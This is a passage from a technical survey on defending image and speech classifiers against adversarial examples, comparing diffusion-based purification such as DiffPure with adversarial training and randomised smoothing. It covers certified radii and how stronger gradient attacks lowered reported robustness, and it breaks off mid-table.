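Random errors at different pixels partly cancel, so evidence spread over many pixels survives more noise. Large features should therefore survive more noise than small ones, and Nie and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces are consistent with this. When $t^*$ rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the clean accuracy of a classifier that detects eyeglasses went from 93.9% to 93.8%, while that of a classifier that detects smiles fell from 89.8% to 87.6%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.0% at $t^* = 0.075$ to 89.0% at 0.1.

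Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 first rose with $t^*$ and then fell. The best $t^*$ was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack, and was largest for an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. Later work found flaws in the adjoint attack used to get these results, so the true best $t^*$ may be higher. When Yuezhang and Wei attacked a similar purifier using the same random numbers in the attack and the test, robust accuracy was still rising at 0.15, the largest value they tried.

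### Do noisy clean and attacked images become alike?

Nie and colleagues explain DiffPure's success with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after the model has added noise up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_t$ and $q_t$ never increases with $t$, because adding the same kind of noise to both can only blur the difference between them. Once the two distributions are nearly alike, a denoiser trained on clean images with added noise should handle both equally well.

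The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show how similar clean and attacked images have become at $t^* = 0.1$. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255. After the multiplication by 0.947, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of about 3.3. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in the direction of the perturbation, so the two versions are still ten standard deviations apart. Small changes to many values add up, which is also why attacks work. The gap shrinks to one standard deviation only at about $t^* = 0.5$, where the noise would also destroy much of the evidence for the class. At the usual settings, most of the defence must therefore come from the denoiser, but the theorem covers only the added noise.

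A second theorem in the same paper bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. These terms are a reason to keep $t^*$ small, but the bound is never smaller than the length of the perturbation, so it doesn't show whether purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and then purified them. Purification increased the average $L_2$ distance from the originals from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any pixel value from 0.031 to 0.316. Similarity to the originals fell from 0.965 to 0.796 on SSIM, a measure designed to follow human perception. Distances also grew with other attacks, with random perturbations, on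 ImageNet, and with two less random versions of the purifier.

They also found that purification made attacked images, as a group, more like clean images, by a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images. But across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy.

### Compression and randomness

Yuezhang and Wei explain that the random numbers used in purification determine where the purifier sends an image, while the purifier itself shrinks the differences between nearby inputs. They purified many slightly different versions of one image, spread around it at an average $L_2$ distance of 1.00. The outputs spread out to a distance of 3.28 when each run used fresh random numbers, but drew together to 0.24 when every run used the same ones.

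They measure the shrinking with a compression rate:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f(x_0+\eta) - f(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

where $f$ is the purifier with its random numbers fixed, $x_0$ the clean image and $\eta$ a small random perturbation. A rate of 0.25 means that a perturbation comes out a quarter as long as it went in. The comparison is with the purified clean image, so a purifier can shrink a perturbation and still send the image far from the original.

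Stronger noise compresses perturbations more. As $t^*$ rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the compression rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20, and robust accuracy with fixed random numbers rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. At $t^* = 0.1$ the rate was 0.231, so a budget of 8/255 has roughly the same effect as a budget of 1.8/255 on the bare classifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a perturbation it takes to change the classifier's prediction at each purified clean image. From this they predicted 26.0% robust accuracy, and they measured 23.7%. For a version with deterministic reverse steps, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. For a version that runs only the reverse steps, without added noise, the prediction of 40.9% was well above the measured 34.9%.

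The predictions may be too high because compression is uneven. For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, Yuezhang and Wei show that a step of size $h$ towards more probable data multiplies a displacement in direction $i$ by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the data in that direction. With $h = 0.01$, a displacement shrinks by 1% where the variance is 1 and by half where it is 0.02. Natural images vary a lot along their surface and very little away from it, so repeated steps remove the part of a perturbation that points away and keep most of the part along the surface. A random perturbation that they tracked through a real diffusion purifier followed roughly this pattern. This is close to what projection does in Defense-GAN, and it leaves an attacker the same opening.

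Yuezhang and Wei attribute the rest of the measured robustness to randomness. In their model of a classifier, each image has one or more worst directions, and a perturbation succeeds if it points close enough to one of them. They tested this without a purifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by gradually turning perturbations from random directions towards the attack direction. For most images, accuracy dropped sharply at some point. A random purifier has a different worst direction for each set of random numbers. Perturbations made for two sets had an average correlation of only 0.08, so a perturbation made for one set usually fails on another.

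The measurements fit this model, but every attack made without knowing the random numbers had a correlation below about 0.2 with the best perturbation for the actual draw. Nobody has tested the model's prediction for a random purifier under a better-aligned attack.

### Whether purifiers undo the perturbation

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They compared eight purifiers, including two filters, JPEG compression and DiffPure, by mapping how each pixel value of the output responds to small changes in the input. For each image, they averaged the output over ten runs to get a baseline. They then added five random patterns, each raising or lowering every pixel value by 16/255, and again averaged ten runs for each. This gave three kinds of location:

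| Output compared with the baseline | How they interpret it |
|---|---|
| moved by 2/255 or less for all five patterns | the purifier removed the change |
| moved further, always in the same direction, although the input moved both ways | the purifier redirected the change |
| anything else | the output is still sensitive to the input |

The second kind of location was more common than the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely restore the original image and usually weaken a perturbation or turn it in a fixed direction. However, they tested random patterns, whereas an attacker would choose patterns that survive purification. Some of the redirection may also be an artefact, because they compared all five patterns with a single baseline averaged over ten runs. With a purifier as random as DiffPure, that average still contains some chance error, which would shift all five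 comparisons the same way and appear on the map as redirection.

Both studies contradict the simple account that the purifier recovers the clean image. Yuezhang and Wei's is the stronger study because it measures real attacks and predicts robust accuracy. Purification can help without recovering the original, since the classifier only needs an image on the right side of its decision boundary.

### Why the identity gradient suits JPEG but not diffusion

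BPDA's identity gradient treats the purifier as leaving its input unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that this fits JPEG and simple filters, whose output stays close to the input. A diffusion purifier, however, makes large structured changes even to clean images.

The accuracy of the identity gradient depends on how the purifier's output responds to small changes in its input, not on how much the purifier alters the image. A purifier that added the same pattern to every image would alter each one a lot, yet the identity gradient would be exactly right because any change to the input would reach the output in full. JPEG rounds away some small changes and exaggerates others, but these effects roughly balance for the coarse patterns, so the identity is a fair approximation there. A diffusion purifier shrinks changes in most directions and preserves them in a few, whereas the identity gradient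 treats all directions alike.

An attacker who uses the identity gradient can move the score in the wrong direction, as the two-pixel example in the section on GANs shows. The projection in that example keeps only the part of a change that runs along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the classifier's score has the gradient (1, −0.5), and the attacker wants to raise the score by changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. Using the identity gradient, the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, but after projection this lowers the score by $0.04\varepsilon$. The true gradient through the projection is (0.12, 0.16), so the attacker should raise both pixels, which raises the score by $0.28\varepsilon$.

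Wang and colleagues' attacks show the same effect on ImageNet pictures. They made perturbations of at most 4/255 against a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers. Perturbations made with the identity gradient fooled the classifier behind DiffPure on 15.8% of images, compared with an error rate of 4.8% without an attack. Those made with the three-step purifier's real gradient fooled it on 63.6%. Against JPEG, the success rate rose from 54.2% to 82.2%, a smaller relative gain. A failed identity-gradient attack is therefore very weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. Yuezhang and Wei used the identity gradient in their ImageNet tests, so the 29.5% accuracy they found with fixed random numbers is probably too high.

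### What recent variants change

Several newer purifiers try to use more noise without losing the content of the image. One approach, guidance by the input, pulls the image towards the input at each reverse step to keep the result consistent with it. But the input contains the perturbation, which a strong pull can bring back. Nie and colleagues tried such a pull in a related method that does not add noise first, and the weakest setting in their search worked best. Guidance by a classifier has a similar weakness. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that a classifier the attacker has already fooled will steer the image further into the wrong class.

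*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise across the image, adding strong noise to the regions the classifier relies on most and weak noise elsewhere. It finds these regions from the classifier's internal activations. The diffusion model first fills in the strongly noised regions, using the rest of the image as context. Once the noise is equally weak everywhere, ordinary denoising removes what remains. The choice of regions depends on the attacked image, so an attacker may be able to shift the strong noise to places where it doesn't disrupt the perturbation. A thorough test would have to attack the choice of regions as well.

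NADD amplifies the noise over the whole image before and during denoising. To keep the content, it corrects the result towards a ring-shaped region around the original image. Nguyen and colleagues reason that an adversarial example lies near a decision boundary, so a purified image very close to the example could easily fall on the wrong side, while one too far away may no longer show the same object. The ring's minimum distance fits Yuezhang and Wei's finding that purifiers work even though they move images away from the originals. In use, however, the purifier can measure distances only from the input, which may have been attacked.

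*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cleans an image by adjusting it to restore the original relations between its patches. It uses a model that hides some patches and rebuilds them from the visible ones. For a clean image, the model relies mainly on similar patches. After an attack, it gives weight to distant and dissimilar ones, and the reconstruction gets much worse, even though the two images look the same to a person. One version uses a masked autoencoder, and another uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained in the same way. The method depends on perturbations disturbing these relations, so an adaptive attacker could search for perturbations that leave them intact.

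### What it costs to run and to test

Computing time depends mostly on how many times the denoiser runs. Nie and colleagues report that classifying one CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at $t^* = 0.1$. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds with DiffPure at $t^* = 0.15$. They conclude that the method is too slow for real-time use.

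Newer hardware and samplers have reduced the time purification takes. On one H100, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image with DiffPure at 100 steps and 1.08 seconds with NADD at 29 steps, which makes NADD about four times as fast. The 47-fold speed-up they advertise is relative to a purifier that cleans each image eight times, using 620 steps in total.

A faster sampler may also protect less. On ImageNet, Yuezhang and Wei measured a compression rate of 0.337 for a 20-step sampler and 0.147 for the ordinary slow one. From these rates, they predict robust accuracies of 0.5% for the 20-step sampler and 42.2% for the slow one. They have not confirmed the predictions with attacks, but anyone who shortens the denoising process should still repeat the robustness tests.

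Testing the defence takes far longer than running it. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step needs 4,000 forward runs per image. At 10.56 seconds each, these would take nearly 12 hours if run one after another. This is why papers on diffusion purifiers, including those by Nie and colleagues and Pei and colleagues, often report robust accuracy on only 512 test images. At a robust accuracy of 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two purifiers may be due to chance.

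Memory is the other obstacle, which Nie and colleagues addressed with a memory-saving adjoint method. They checked its gradients on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where the exact answer is known, and the error shrank as the step size did. That check could not show how well the method works with a real denoising network and thousands of pixels.

Purifiers with fewer steps are easier to test with exact gradients. Pei and colleagues replaced a procedure that repeats each denoising step about 20 times with one extra denoiser run per step, so a tester can compute the full gradient on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. If a purifier doesn't fit in memory, a tester can use the method of Wang and colleagues, which computes exact gradients through a short diffusion purifier and transfers the resulting attack to the larger one. Their attack took 2.3 minutes per image. If a transfer attack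 fails, that is only weak evidence that the purifier is robust, but this one's success against DiffPure shows that a purifier too large to differentiate can still be attacked.

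## Noise and denoising for a provable guarantee

Testing a defence with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, whereas randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A theorem then gives a distance within which no perturbation can change that answer.

### The vote and its radius

Let $f$ be any classifier, and let $\varepsilon$ be random noise with an independent value for each pixel or audio sample, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

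$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big).$$

Suppose the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

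The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. For a given starting share $p_A$ of the cloud on the correct side of the decision boundary, that share falls fastest when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length $d$, the share is therefore at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. If $p_A$ is 90%, the flat boundary is 1.28$\sigma$ from the centre, and the share is at least 74% after a shift of half that radius and 50% after a shift of the full radius.

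Cohen and colleagues also showed that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. The proof holds for any $f$, including a network of any size or a random function. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee out to a stated radius.

### What the radius covers

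An attacker who can change each of $n$ values by at most $c$ can move the input by at most $c\sqrt{n}$. A radius $R$ therefore covers every $c$ below $R/\sqrt{n}$. For the radius of 0.32, this limit is about 1.5/255 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and about 0.0025 on one second of audio with 16,000 samples.

The image figure is far below 1.74, the maximum length of a perturbation under the usual cap of 8/255. Extending the guarantee to that length with $\sigma = 1$ would require a vote share of 96%, and noise that strong hides much of the picture.

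The audio figure falls within the usual range of 0.0001 to 0.01, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is louder than most speech. With $\sigma = 0.01$, which is more realistic for speech recognition, the same vote shares cover a cap of only 0.0001 on one second of audio. On ten seconds they cover 0.00003, about one step of 16-bit audio.

The guarantee is more useful against concentrated changes, since a radius of 0.32 covers changing a single pixel value by up to nearly a third of its range. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, smoothing also worked well for speaker recognition when the attack could change each sample only by a limited amount, but these tests do not prove a guarantee.

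### How many copies the proof needs

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on the class's true share, using a method that is wrong at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If the limit is above one half, give all the remaining share to a single rival and compute the radius. Otherwise abstain.

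The number of copies in the second step limits the radius, even when every copy gets the same answer. The procedure gives these radii for $\sigma = 0.25$:

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – |
| 10 | under 0.001 | none |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. A system that only needs the winning class can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also exploit abstention, since a perturbation just inside the radius can bring the vote close to even. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the main weakness of randomised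 smoothing.

### Why a denoiser helps

On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical $L_2$ length of about 14, more than forty times the radius in the example. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on images this noisy, so its predictions for the noisy copies disagree and the certified radius falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, their network reached 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

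Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$. The denoiser's task is also much easier than that of a purifier such as Defense-GAN, because it only has to remove random noise of known strength that the defender added, and this requires no knowledge of the attacker's perturbation.

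Some denoisers were trained to restore the original pixels, and others to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The gradients of commercial image services could not be computed, so the denoisers for those services were trained using substitute classifiers. At a radius of 0.5, a standard ImageNet classifier had 4% certified accuracy without a denoiser and 33% with one. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%, so the denoiser made up only part of the difference.

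### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model expects an image multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha(t)$, so they choose the time at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)},$$

with $\sigma$ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They multiply the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$, run the network once to predict the clean image, and classify the result. Their ImageNet classifier was 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. With 10,000 copies per image, the whole system gave these results:

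| $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the sampling test can certify a radius of at most 3.2$\sigma$, even when all 10,000 votes agree. The best earlier certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 57%, so 71.1% was a large advance in 2022, though part of the gain came from a classifier pretrained on more data than earlier defences had used. A radius of 0.5 is also small for an image with 224 × 224 × 3 values. If every value can change, it guarantees protection only when each changes by at most about a third of one level out of 255. The common ImageNet cap of 4/255 per value allows a perturbation of length about 6.1, twice the largest radius in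 the table.

Running the diffusion model for many steps, as is usual, gave sharper images but lower accuracy, because each step adds new noise and the model fills in details that were not in the original. The randomness seems to matter more than the number of steps. A deterministic sampler that runs the network 35 times raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at $\sigma = 1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise reports that extra random steps lower clean accuracy on ImageNet.

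Other work tries to make the classifier's votes more consistent. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after purification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones the classifier learned from by training the classifier on the hardest cases. The paper claims the best certified results for diffusion denoised smoothing.

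Carlini and colleagues had already found that simple fine-tuning on denoised images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 91.2% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%. The adversarially trained network of Wang and colleagues kept 84.86% accuracy under attacks of essentially that size. The true gap may be smaller than 19 points, because 65.5% is a lower limit on accuracy under such attacks and 84.86% is an upper limit.

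### Spoken commands

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, applied the one-step method to one-second recordings of the ten spoken digits. Their defence, AudioPure, uses a diffusion model trained on waveforms. They certified it with 100,000 noisy copies per recording and got these accuracies at $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
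|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 30% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| trained on noise | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| ordinary, with diffusion denoiser | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |

The denoiser helps most at large radii, but accuracy is much lower with the guarantee than without it. AudioPure in its usual form, with much less noise and no vote, had 97% clean accuracy and 84% accuracy under a PGD attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.253, compared with 40% certified accuracy at almost the same radius. The 84% may be too high, because the attack used the adjoint method that later work on diffusion purifiers found to be flawed. The noise level is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix treats $\sigma$ as a variance in its formula for the noise.

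*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) stresses that a certificate covers only the space in which the defender adds the noise, so a radius for spectrograms does not directly guarantee robustness to changes in the waveform. The paper also recommends that researchers report how they set the volume. If a system amplifies a quiet recording by a factor of twenty before adding noise, a radius of 0.25 on the amplified recording corresponds to 0.0125 on the original.

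*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) adds more noise to a speech model's internal representation in some directions than in others. This certifies up to 10 percentage points more than adding equal noise in every direction. The proof requires the same noise distribution for the clean and the attacked input, so a version that adapts the noise to each moment of speech has no certificate. The paper reports that version's test results separately.

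### Whole transcripts

Voting is harder in speech recognition because the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so a majority vote could not choose between them. They instead used ROVER, which lines up the transcripts in time and picks the most common word at each position. The table shows the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser, on unattacked audiobook recordings. Without added noise it was 9.7%.

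| Method | $\sigma = 0.01$ | $\sigma = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| one noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| vote on whole transcripts, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| vote on words, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| vote on words, with a noise-reducing filter | 14% | 26% |
| vote on words, recogniser trained on noise | 9% | 12% |

Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy transcripts, more than half, have a word error rate below $k$ against some sentence. Then more than half still do after any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The guarantee covers the individual noisy transcripts, not the transcript that the word vote assembles from them. They did not certify any recordings, because each would take thousands of runs of a large recogniser.

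In attack tests, the defence withstood far larger perturbations than the formula could prove safe. A targeted attack on the undefended recogniser needed a perturbation 27 decibels quieter than the recording. Against the noise-trained versions, it needed one only 14 or 8 decibels quieter, about as loud as the noise the defence itself adds. On a ten-second recording, a perturbation of that size is roughly 300 times the radius that a 90% share would certify. The attack accounted for the defence's randomness by averaging its gradients over 16 random draws, but a stronger attack might succeed with a quieter perturbation.

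### Purification without a certificate

DiffPure also adds noise and removes it. Since $f$ may be random, the same proof applies to a majority vote over many DiffPure runs, which would be a smoothed classifier with a valid radius. At the 10.56 seconds per image that Nie and colleagues measured, 100,000 runs would take about 12 days. DiffPure's noise at $t^* = 0.1$ corresponds to $\sigma = 0.17$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, so even if every run agreed, the radius would be 0.65, which covers a cap of 3/255 on CIFAR-10. At that noise level, the proof therefore cannot certify any robustness that DiffPure has at 8/255.

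DiffPure ordinarily runs once, and that single vote cannot show whether the winning class would get 99% or 51% of the votes over many runs. Near the edge of the radius, a single run may be wrong almost half the time even when the majority is right. The theorem limits how fast the chance of a correct answer can fall, but does not guarantee the answer of any one run.

A one-step denoiser makes the vote much faster, but it is still slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second, so 100,000 take about two minutes. Their ImageNet system took 1.5 seconds per copy, or about four hours for 10,000. An engineer can run the vote on a test set in advance to learn how often the guarantee holds, but a guarantee for a new input requires a full set of noisy copies of that input.

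## Results on images

In 2022, DiffPure appeared to be more robust than any adversarially trained network of the same design. Better attacks have since cut its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a third, and stricter scoring cuts it further. Adversarial training has kept improving and now leads on CIFAR-10 in clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet, adversarial training leads in robust accuracy, but DiffPure loses less clean accuracy when both are applied to the same network design.

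### How DiffPure's score fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations capped at 8/255. They ran AutoAttack with 20 random draws per gradient and computed the gradients with the adjoint method. With DiffPure, a WRN-28-10 classifier (a WideResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard width) had 70.64% robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, the best WRN-28-10 trained without extra data had 65.24%.

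In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shortened purifier that fits in memory, then used the resulting images to attack the full one. The shortened purifier covers the same range of noise in fewer, larger steps.

| Attack on DiffPure | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | purifier treated as the identity | 81.45% |
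| PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | shortened purifier | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | shortened purifier | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points, to 46.84%. Even this figure may be too high, because the shortened purifier is also an approximation.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, computed exact gradients with checkpointing. They also gave the attack a second goal, which is to push the partly denoised image away from the noised image at the same noise level partway through purification. The gradient for this goal passes back through fewer steps, so it should be less likely to vanish. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.88%, almost exactly what Lee and Kim had found without the second goal, so the exact gradients probably caused most of the drop.

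*ADBM* reports a similar 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure, using PGD with exact gradients and many random draws. Nie and colleagues had measured 70.64% with random reverse steps and only 39.86% with deterministic ones. Under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 45.83% with random steps and 41.21% with a deterministic sampler, and its clean accuracy is 90.49% and 93.50% respectively. Most of the apparent benefit of random steps seems to have come from the weaker attack that Nie and colleagues used.

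Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over random purifications can mislead the attacker. Suppose that raising a pixel would fool the classifier in 60% of purifications and lowering it would do so in the other 40%, but the gradients are twice as large in the second group. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so PGD lowers the pixel and succeeds in 40% of runs instead of 60%. DiffHammer samples ten purifications, estimates which of them a single perturbation could defeat, and gives those more weight. With the larger WRN-70-16 as the classifier, DiffPure classified images correctly in 52.73% of runs under ordinary PGD and 42.54% under DiffHammer.

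They also scored DiffPure more strictly, counting an image as correct only if it was classified correctly after all ten purifications. By this rule, accuracy was 22.66% on attacked images and 76.56% on unattacked images, compared with 90.98% on unattacked images for an average run. The lower robust figure is best quoted with the lower clean figure, since both use the stricter rule.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier programs for computing exact gradients. A widely used software library rounds time values, so the denoiser could use slightly different values in the forward and backward passes. Some attacks averaged too few draws because the software processed them one at a time. For purifiers that use the input as a guide, the programs omitted the gradient through the guide. With these errors corrected, 10.16% of images were classified correctly in all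 ten purifications under DiffHammer's attack, down from 22.66%. The figure was 17.19% under AutoAttack with exact gradients. When the system took a majority vote of the ten purifications, it classified 39.45% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

Kassis and colleagues obtained the 17.19% by checking ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopping at the first error, so an image could face 1,000 purifications. An image misclassified 1% of the time regardless of the attack would have a 90% chance of surviving ten purifications but almost no chance of surviving 1,000. In another test, they purified only the final adversarial example, 20 times, and WRN-28-10 classified 30.86% of images correctly every time. For an attacker who gets a single attempt, the average-run figures are more relevant, and they fall between about 42% and 48% under the strongest attacks.

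### How defenders have responded

After their re-test, Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier. It cleans the image eight times, starting with little noise and adding more in the last rounds, and takes a vote over ten runs. On CIFAR-10 this requires 4,700 denoiser calls per image. Accuracy under their attack was 55.82%, about nine points higher than DiffPure's. However, they could attack the purifier only through shortened versions of it, and gradient errors tend to matter more in longer computations, so this figure may overstate its robustness.

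Other designs pull the image towards the input during denoising. The best known, GDMP, had reported about 76% under BPDA, and Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06%. They also varied the pull:

| Pull towards the input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.70% | 38.44% |
| pixel differences | 89.96% | 24.06% |
| structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 6.88% |

Pulling the generated image toward the input also brings back the adversarial perturbation, as expected. MimicDiffusion generates the image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its claimed robust accuracy was 92.67%, but the evaluation left out the gradient through the guide. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient in the attack, robust accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and only 2.73% of images were classified correctly in all 128.

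*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) accepts much of the criticism, arguing that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to evade attacks and have little ability to remove perturbations. It proposes training the diffusion model on perturbed images, with the perturbations reshaped to look more like the Gaussian noise such models are normally trained on.

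### CIFAR-10 side by side

All robust accuracies in this table are for a cap of 8/255.

| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% | AutoAttack | 10,000 |
| adversarial training, 2021 | WRN-28-10 | 87.51% | 63.38% | AutoAttack | 10,000 |
| adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack | 10,000 |
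| ME-Net (random pixel deletion and matrix completion) | – | – | 15% | PGD, 40 draws | – |
| DiffPure, first report | WRN-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 512 |
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 90.07% | 46.84% | PGD, shortened purifier | 512 |
| DiffPure, Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 89.02% | 46.88% | DiffAttack | perhaps 64 |
| DiffPure, *ADBM* | – | 90.49% | 45.83% | PGD, exact gradient | – |
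| DiffPure, average run | WRN-70-16 | 90.98% | 42.54% | DiffHammer | 512 |
| DiffPure, vote of ten | WRN-70-16 | 91.02% | 39.45% | AutoAttack, exact gradient | 256 |
| DiffPure, right in all ten | WRN-70-16 | 89.06% | 17.19% | AutoAttack, exact gradient | 256 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | WRN-28-10 | 90.16% | 55.82% | PGD, shortened purifier | 512 |

The fairest comparison is between the 2021 network and Lee and Kim's test of DiffPure, because both use the same classifier design and report robust accuracy as the lower of the results under AutoAttack and PGD. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is 16.5 points higher than DiffPure's, and its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower. The robust accuracy gap depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack alone, the two are nearly level, at 63.38% for the 2021 network and 63.60% for DiffPure. Lee and Kim found a larger gap on SVHN, a set of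 photographed house numbers, where robust accuracy was 60.90% for an adversarially trained network and 34.30% for DiffPure.

Bartoldson and colleagues' network has about 27 points higher robust accuracy than DiffPure, partly because its classifier is much larger. A larger classifier also helps DiffPure a little, raising its robust accuracy from 46.84% with WRN-28-10 to 51.13% with WRN-70-16 in Lee and Kim's tests. Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy, is the better choice when accuracy on unattacked images matters more.

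The table leaves out Zhang and colleagues' image-to-image translation because they did not test it with adaptive attacks. The first results for any new purifier also deserve caution until another team has attacked it with exact gradients. DiffPure was first tested with a serious adaptive attack, and its reported robust accuracy was still more than 20 points too high.

### ImageNet side by side

The cap here is 4/255. JPEG and CRDR, the learned compressor with adjustable realism, protected a classifier with about 81% clean accuracy.

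| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ResNet-50 | about 76% | about 0% | PGD | – |
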